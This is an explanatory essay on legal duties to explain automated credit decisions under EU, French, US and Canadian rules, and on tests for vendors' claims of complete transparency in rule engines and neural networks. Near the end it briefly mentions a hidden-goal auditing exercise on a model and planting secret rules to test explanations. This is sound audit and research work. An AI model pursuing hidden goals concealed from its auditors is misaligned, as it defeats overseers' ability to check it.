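The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the duty to log events and the duty to explain decisions in different articles. Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. For a lending system, the log doesn't have to include a reason for the decision, or even the rule that fired. A dated line reading "Rule 1 fired, loan refused" might be enough, and so might a neural network's inputs, score and version number.

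Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects her. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right applies even when a person took part in the decision. The log line would not meet this requirement because it doesn't show whether a clerk reviewed the result, and "Rule 1" means nothing to someone who hasn't read the rules.

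Amendments in July 2026 delayed the logging duty but left the date for explanations alone, as the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows:

| Duty, for a system that assesses credit | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events (Article 12) | its maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26) | the lender | 2 December 2027 |
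| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | the lender | 2 August 2026 |

So for 16 months a lender may have to explain decisions made by a system that doesn't yet have to keep logs. The right to an explanation may also be weak during that time, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU also postponed the article that classifies credit assessment as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system counts yet. Some systems may be exempt for longer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

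The lender's two hand-written rules probably fall outside the Act. Its introduction excludes systems that only apply rules that people alone have defined, which would probably exclude a system like Robodebt too. The boundary isn't sharp, because the 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that inspection bodies may assess, and MYCIN was an expert system. But the Act mostly leaves hand-written rules to other laws, rather than treating them as compliant because they are transparent.

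### A phone contract for €10 a month

One of those laws, the GDPR, applies to both rule engines and neural networks. Its strictest provisions cover fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can usually ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025.

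*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

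Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the assessment, and the phone company made the decision, but these provisions can still apply to a credit score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, and the ruling became final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done its duty, although the company had provided nothing new. The customer challenged this, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same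 value. The expert also wanted her to have scores the same calculation had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU set a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A complete record of a network's arithmetic would therefore fail as an explanation, and so would a rule engine's log if it ran to hundreds of lines. Even when the process is complex, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

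The ruling doesn't prevent a lender from disclosing a formula that people can read. For the loan policy, the best explanation would probably be the two rules in plain English, and "two points for high debt, one each for a low income and a recent job, and we refuse at two" is almost as good.

The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful. If the real assessment produced a different result from the one equal weighting would give, the CJEU requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached that result, even if an account of equal weighting sounds plausible. The court didn't adopt the expert's plan to let the customer test the explanation against other people's scores, so it is harder for an applicant to discover an unfaithful explanation unless the explanation contradicts the outcome, as it did here.

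The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender can't do this from the log of Rule 1, which leaves out the debt, so it would have to give the refused applicant her contrastive explanations. A lender with a neural network could also find these by changing the inputs and running the network again, so a rule engine has little advantage on this point.

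Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is sensible when a lender fears applicants will game its rules, because someone outside the company still reads them.

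These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU had proposed amendments to the GDPR that were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect.

### French limits on algorithms that act alone

France has stricter rules for public authorities. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws respect the constitution, upheld a law that let authorities base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Its decision, number 2018-765 DC, relied on several safeguards:

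- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how it applied the algorithm.
- If a person appeals to the authority, it can't rely on the algorithm alone a second time.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

In France, a public authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if a legally protected secret prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works. Under the CJEU's ruling, a private company with such a secret can keep using its system while a court weighs the secret against the customer's rights. The French approach seems right for the state, since citizens can't switch to another tax authority.

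The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled the person's case. It concluded that no authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This condition excludes only systems that revise their own rules, so it is narrower than the ban on machine learning that people sometimes describe. A network that retrains itself every night on new repayments breaks it unless an official approves each version, but a network whose weights haven't changed since it was trained last year does not. The authority might still be unable to explain the unchanged network in enough detail. A rule engine could also break the condition. If a program raised the income limit from 24,000 whenever defaults increased, every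 decision would have a readable trace, but no official would have approved the limit in it.

If a French public agency used the loan engine, French administrative law would entitle the applicant to learn, on request, which data the agency used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights it applied to her case, and the operations the program performed. The line "Rule 1 fired, loan refused" would not be enough. These requirements come closer to a complete record than anything the CJEU requires, and the agency must also make the information intelligible. That is easy with two rules but may be impossible with a network that has millions of weights.

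### Principal reasons in American lending

American law requires much less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A lender does not satisfy Regulation B by citing "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach a qualifying score. "Rule 1 fired" does little more than cite an internal policy, so the raw log line is insufficient here too.

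*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". If a factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice reading "income; length of employment" would probably be enough. The Bureau adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

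That notice could lawfully leave out the debt. Listing debt as a reason might be inaccurate, since the engine never considered it. If the lender swapped the order of its two rules, the correct notice for the same applicant would give "debt" as the reason instead. A notice that meets the American standard therefore reflects how the engine reached its decision in that run, but an applicant who acts on it could still be refused again. A lender that wants to help her can mention the debt in a separate paragraph of advice.

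The single neuron makes the same decisions as the two rules, but its notice would be different, because it always scores all three facts. The CFPB allows various methods of choosing reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed. For the neuron, those are approved applicants with one point, from either a low income or a recent job. If the two kinds are equally common, the comparison is:

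| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Income | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This notice would list debt first, while the rule engine's notice omits it. Both would be lawful, but the neuron's notice is more useful to her.

A similar principle applies to lenders that combine a score with a person's judgement. If an applicant passes the score but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score falls into a grey area and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

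A lender must also disclose a factor it actually used, such as "age of automobile," even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The same would apply to a strange pattern that a neural network had learned, if someone could identify it. The applicant would learn what counted against her but, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, not why it should count.

In 2022 the CFPB confirmed in a circular that lenders owe specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that pick reasons from the official sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new circular from May 2026 that makes the same point as the 2022 one, but the description is so close to the 2022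 circular that the two may have been mixed up.

The withdrawal didn't exempt lenders that use neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it left the statute and the official interpretation in place, and that a 2026 change to Regulation B kept the duty to notify applicants. That change, which Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* dates to 21 July, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender whose network relies on postcodes may now face less risk under Regulation B if this disproportionately harms such a group, but it must still name the postcode if that was a principal reason for a refusal.

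### What a bank supervisor wants to see

Financial supervisors ask about the model as a whole. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has issued a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

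Under the guideline, an institution should keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, document how it works, have people independent of its developers review it, and monitor it until it is retired. Riskier models should get more scrutiny. The definition of a model covers methods based on judgement as well as statistical and machine learning methods, so a bank's hand-written credit policy could count, even though the AI Act would probably exclude it.

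The log of Rule 1 would help very little here. A supervisor would want to know who chose 24,000 as the limit for a low income, what evidence they had, who reviewed the choice and whether applicants just below the limit default more often. A bank with good model documentation could answer all of these, but E-23 gives the refused applicant no right to read the answers.

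## How to test a claim of complete transparency

A bank that buys a decision system has to answer its supervisor's questions about software another company wrote, and some vendors promise that this will be easy. In *AI explainability*, Geerlings (2025) promises "100% Explainability" from the binary constraint systems of Dweve, a company Geerlings co-founded and runs. If a trace lists constraints C1, C2 and C5, Geerlings calls the statement that they caused the decision "literal truth". Literal Labs' *Explainable AI* promises "no explanation gap" for Logic-Based Networks, which learn clauses of the form "if A and B and not C, vote for class X". Both companies base their claims on the design of their products and give no test results.

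Literal Labs is right that a clause that fired was part of the computation, whereas a SHAP score is calculated afterwards. But one clause's vote doesn't settle the outcome. If 40 clauses vote to refuse a loan and 38 vote to grant it, a trace that lists all 78 is exact but doesn't show the reader what the refusal depended on.

### Constraints made from XNOR and bit counts

According to Geerlings, Dweve's constraints use two operations, XNOR and popcount. XNOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they are the same. Popcount counts the 1s in a string of bits. Together, they count how many inputs match a stored pattern, and a constraint can fire when the count reaches a threshold.

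A binarised neural network computes in the same way. Its weights and its neurons' outputs are all either +1 or −1, which the chip stores as 1 and 0. Multiplying two such values gives +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, so XNOR does the multiplication. If p of a neuron's n inputs match its weights, the matches add p and the mismatches subtract n − p:

> weighted sum = p − (n − p) = 2p − n

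The bit count therefore gives the weighted sum, and the stored pattern is the list of weights. Together with the threshold, they form a neuron. The author note on Geerlings's own page mentions work on "binary neural networks and constraint-based reasoning".

The lender's first policy fits this form. Its constraint takes four inputs: low income, recent job, and high debt entered twice, because high debt counts double and a binary weight can't be 2. The lender refuses the loan if at least two of the four inputs match the pattern 1111. This is the same calculation as the loan neuron from earlier, so it can be called either a neuron or a constraint.

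Geerlings describes the constraints as logical rules such as "If A AND B, then C." A bit count works as "and" if every input has to match, as "or" if one match is enough, and as a vote if the threshold is anywhere in between. Expressing the constraint "at least 10 of these 20 bits match" as if-then rules that use only "and" takes 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing 10 bits out of 20.

Constraints that are easy to read separately can also be hard to read together. Suppose another lender checks applications for four possible problems. C1 fires if there is at least one problem, C2 if there are at least two, and so on up to C4. A final constraint refuses the loan if at least three of these four results match the corresponding digits of the pattern 1010.

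| Problems | Constraints that fire | Results | XNOR with 1010 | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0000 | 0101 | 2 | grant |
| 1 | C1 | 1000 | 1101 | 3 | refuse |
| 2 | C1, C2 | 1100 | 1001 | 2 | grant |
| 3 | C1, C2, C3 | 1110 | 1011 | 3 | refuse |
| 4 | C1, C2, C3, C4 | 1111 | 1010 | 2 | grant |

This is the parity policy on a small scale. An applicant with three problems gets the exact trace "C1, C2 and C3 fired, loan refused". Few readers would guess from it that a fourth problem would get the applicant the loan. A commercial system could have thousands of constraints, many of which take other constraints' results as inputs. Its trace would be just as exact, but someone would still have to find out what the constraints mean, how many of them matter to a decision and how they interact.

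### Six tests of a trace

The same tests work for rule systems and neural networks. This table applies the first six to the loan engine's bare log line and to the trace of the four-problem lender, which is a small binarised network:

| Test | A claim of completeness fails if | "Rule 1 fired" | "C1, C2 and C3 fired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State where the trace begins and ends | a step outside the trace can change the outcome | fails: someone chose the limit for a low income | fails: someone chose what counts as a problem |
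| 2. Replay the decision from the record | the outcome differs, or the record lacks something the replay needs | fails without the facts and the rules | fails without the inputs, patterns and thresholds |
| 3. Hold the stated reasons fixed and vary everything else | the outcome changes | passes: a low income and a recent job guarantee refusal | fails: all three still fire if there is a fourth problem |
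| 4. Make the change that should reverse the decision | the outcome stays the same | fails: a raise doesn't help an applicant with high debt | passes: clearing one problem works |
| 5. Search for an unmentioned input that matters | changing it, alone or with others, is part of a way to reverse the decision | fails: debt matters | passes, if the constraints' definitions come with the trace |
| 6. Count the rival explanations that pass equally well | there are others, and the vendor presents one as *the* reason | fails: high debt alone is also enough | passes: the only minimal sufficient reason contains all four facts |

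The network's trace passes more of these tests than the rule engine's, although its policy is absurd. It fails the third test because it lists only the constraints that fired, but the refusal also depends on C4 not firing.

A vendor can pass the first test with a modest claim, such as "our trace starts with three recorded facts and ends with the outcome". In an example from Literal Labs, a clause for monitoring machinery votes "anomaly" if vibration in a certain band is high, the temperature is elevated and the vibration has become more variable. A trace that starts with "high" and "elevated" leaves out the step that turned sensor readings into those words. An explanation of a neural network has the same gap if it starts with numbers extracted from a letter.

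A binarised network is easier to replay exactly than a language model because its bit counts are whole numbers, so rounding can't make the result depend on the order of addition. A buyer should check that no part of the system still uses rounded decimals. For a rule engine, the replay should also enter the facts in their original order, in case the engine gives priority to the newest one.

For the third test, a solver can sometimes check every possible case, but this can take too long for a large rule list or network. A tester can instead try a random sample of variations, and a single one that changes the outcome is enough to disprove a guarantee that it won't change. If 3,000 random variations all leave the outcome unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about one variation in 1,000 would change it. However, someone may later contest a case that is one of those rare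 exceptions.

The fourth test applies to Geerlings's promise that the system can name a failed constraint and the feature to modify. The applicant with three problems failed only C4 of the four constraints, and acquiring a fourth problem would satisfy it. This change would reverse the decision, but no lender would want to recommend it. A tester should therefore record whether the suggested change is sensible as well as whether it reverses the decision.

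Unmentioned inputs are easier to search for in a rule engine than in a neural network, because a tester can exclude any fact that no rule reads. In most networks, every input is connected to the output. The remaining inputs need testing in combination, because changing one alone may have no effect, as with the refused applicant's debt. There are 190 pairs to try with 20 inputs and 499,500 with 1,000, so testers will usually have to start with the inputs they suspect, such as postcode.

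A tester can count rival explanations of a network by repeating the search for a circuit with different examples. Anani and colleagues note that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably. Their certified circuits, which leave out unstable components, were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. A vendor who found five circuits and shows one should disclose the other four, although having rival explanations isn't a fault in itself.

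### Can people predict the next decision?

The seventh test is whether an explanation helps people to predict decisions they haven't seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the outcome of a new case. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how a change to a known case would affect its outcome, as the language models did in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The claim fails if explanations hardly improve people's accuracy. To compare the two systems, testers can give one group a rule engine's traces and another group explanations of a neural network that does the same job.

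In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to grade wine and to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, using six measurements for each. They then asked 340 people to predict the networks' answers. Each person had a small decision tree that imitated the network, a table of weights, or a mixture of the two. With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the answers for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. From memory, they correctly predicted 63.9% for each, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

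The trees had only two or three levels and agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown, so anyone who read them perfectly would have scored 90%. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed comprehension questions, so the general public would probably do worse than the participants did.

Neither format was better on every task. For mushrooms, people who could see the weights scored only 65.6%, but for wine, people remembered the weights better than the tree and scored 72.3% from memory. In another task, people had to reverse the network's answer by changing one measurement. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the tree's thresholds, but the network's real boundary was elsewhere. A rule engine's own rules wouldn't have this fault, because the engine applies those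 same thresholds when it makes a decision.

Even a completely correct explanation can leave people unable to state a simple rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The rule was that a peak in one stretch of the line meant class A and a valley there meant class B. The explanation highlighted that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight to make it partly wrong. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted 20 more classifications.

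| Share of the highlight that was correct | Average accuracy | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance was again 50%. The difference between the top two rows may be noise, but the drop to 70% correctness was clear, and nobody in the two lowest groups scored above 75%. In the top group, some people did very well and others scored close to chance. The task was hard because the highlight showed where to look but not what to look for, and random wobbles sometimes hid the peak or valley.

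Baer and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations. The ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights, so a vendor can't replace this test with a satisfaction survey.

Even simple models can be hard for people to understand. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit texts and watch a model's predictions and explanations change, but the explanations didn't help them predict its later outputs, even when the model only added up a weight for each word. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports that people answered questions about diabetes risk at least as well with a large decision tree as with a much shorter rule list. They had trouble seeing that only the first three lines of the list mattered for certain patients. The length of a rule list is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on people.

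Someone who can predict a model's output may still trust the model too much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But for two apartments that the model priced badly, their own estimates were worse than those of people who had a black box. A bank that wants its staff to catch a model's mistakes should test whether they can do so, separately from whether they can predict its output.

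### Comparison with random systems

The eighth test repeats the explanation on a randomized version of the system. If the method produces equally convincing explanations for a system that has learned nothing, its explanations are weak evidence about the trained one. For a network, the tester can scramble the weights. For learned rules or clauses, the tester can shuffle the outcomes in the training data and train again. For a hand-written engine, the tester can compare the stated reason with random sets of facts of the same size, which should guarantee the outcome much less often than the stated reason does.

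*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained language models with the same models given random weights, using sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for nameable features. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described the features, and the score measured how well its descriptions identified examples. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models.

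The random networks had features because their input was real text. One feature in a random network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes, while one in the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to only one or a few. The usual score didn't reflect this difference.

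Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted its features, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. In a test of changing one fact in the language model's output without disturbing others, it scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72.

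However, features that can turn by 37 degrees can learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity much less accurately. The standard measures can therefore detect a fully random autoencoder to some extent, but they can't show that features are meaningful. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds some evidence in favour of trained features. Their effects on the model's output were easier to explain in later layers, while the effects of random features made no sense even in those layers. This suggests testing what a feature does as well as what activates it.

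Circuits have done better in this kind of comparison. Khadka tested the circuits that the trained search program had found for seven new behaviours. The circuit for choosing a pronoun that matches a name kept about 2% of GPT-2 small's connections and scored 0.997 for faithfulness. Random sets of connections of the same size as the circuits scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours. Khadka also compared circuits with equally large sets chosen by a standard importance score, which is a harder test, and the circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours.

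### Planting a rule and looking for it

For most systems, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. In the ninth test, the buyer therefore builds in a known rule and asks people who don't know it to find it. The buyer could add a secret pattern to the training data, such as refusing everyone from one postcode who recently started a job, and give outside testers only the vendor's traces. With a hand-written engine, the buyer could add the rule directly. The buyer must confirm that the trained system follows the pattern, because otherwise a failure to find it wouldn't show that the traces are incomplete.

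Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in artificial data, with about 20 active in each example, and set four types of autoencoder to find the correct number. All four reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variation. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the planted features, and the best found 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, the best type found 99.9%, while another found three of the 3,200.

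Features that cover most of a network's activity could therefore omit whatever made a contested case unusual, as circuits could. A vendor that shows only the learned clauses that fire most often could omit it too.

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 networks with known circuits, and Tracr, which turns a written program into a transformer. They say a method should recover these mechanisms before anyone uses it on an opaque model. The hidden-goal exercise that Barez and colleagues describe, in which several teams searched one model, follows the same design on a larger scale.

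### A checklist for auditors

Published explanations of real networks have also had mixed results when other researchers checked them. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs the same mathematical operation. In 2025 a third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experiments differed. Another researcher retested the GPT-2 circuit for names with a stricter method, and the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers and reported them in an online comment that most readers of the original paper would not see.

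Lan and colleagues mainly call for a public platform to collect such checks, and expect auditing standards to grow out of it. As a first example, they give ten steps for auditing a claim based on patching:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test answers have leaked into the study.
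4. Check that the altered prompts are realistic and really change the behaviour.
5. Check that the measure fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the patched components are the ones the claim is about.
7. Record the results for normal and altered prompts before any patching.
8. Reproduce some of the reported results.
9. Repeat the analysis with other measures, alterations, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal claim, look for redundant or opposing components, and write down the limits.

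They illustrate the steps with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes every check until the auditors examine its measure, the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose patching a component raises that probability from 10% to 20%, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%. The component looks important, but "not urgent" is twice as likely as "urgent" both before and after patching. The auditors switch to a measure that compares the two answers and find that several components have no effect or the opposite effect.

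Most of the list would suit a rule system with little change. An auditor of the loan engine would collect the rule version instead of the model version, use realistic applications instead of prompts, and vary the order of the facts instead of the random seed. The sixth step would catch a vendor who tests one rule but makes a claim about the whole policy. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they offer theirs as a guide that others should revise. Their checklist also has no step for testing whether the bank's staff can use the explanation.

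### Evidence that would vindicate the seller

A seller of binary constraints could turn out to be right. A monitor for one machine might need only a dozen clauses about temperature and vibration, and an engineer might be able to follow all of them. For a larger system, these results would be convincing:

| Open question | Evidence in the seller's favour |
|---|---|
| What do the constraints mean? | Outsiders name each constraint, and the names predict when it fires in new cases, much better than for a copy trained on shuffled outcomes |
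| How many matter to one decision? | The seller publishes the total, and a solver finds a short sufficient reason for nearly every decision in a random sample |
| How do they interact? | People who have the trace predict new outcomes and the effects of changes, and testers who have only the traces find most of the planted rules |

The buyer should choose the cases and set the pass marks before testing starts, so that the seller can't pick favourable examples or decide afterwards that a poor score was good enough. The buyer should also run the same tests, on the same task, on an ordinary neural network with a good explanation tool. If people predict the network's decisions as well as they predict those of the seller's system, the system's constraints add little transparency, even if their record is exact.

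Reproducibility is much easier to prove than the rest of the claim. If the seller stores every input, pattern and threshold, and an outsider can replay a large random sample of decisions without a mismatch, the seller has good grounds to advertise 100% reproducibility. The maker of an ordinary neural network could justify the same claim by fixing the order in which the network adds numbers.
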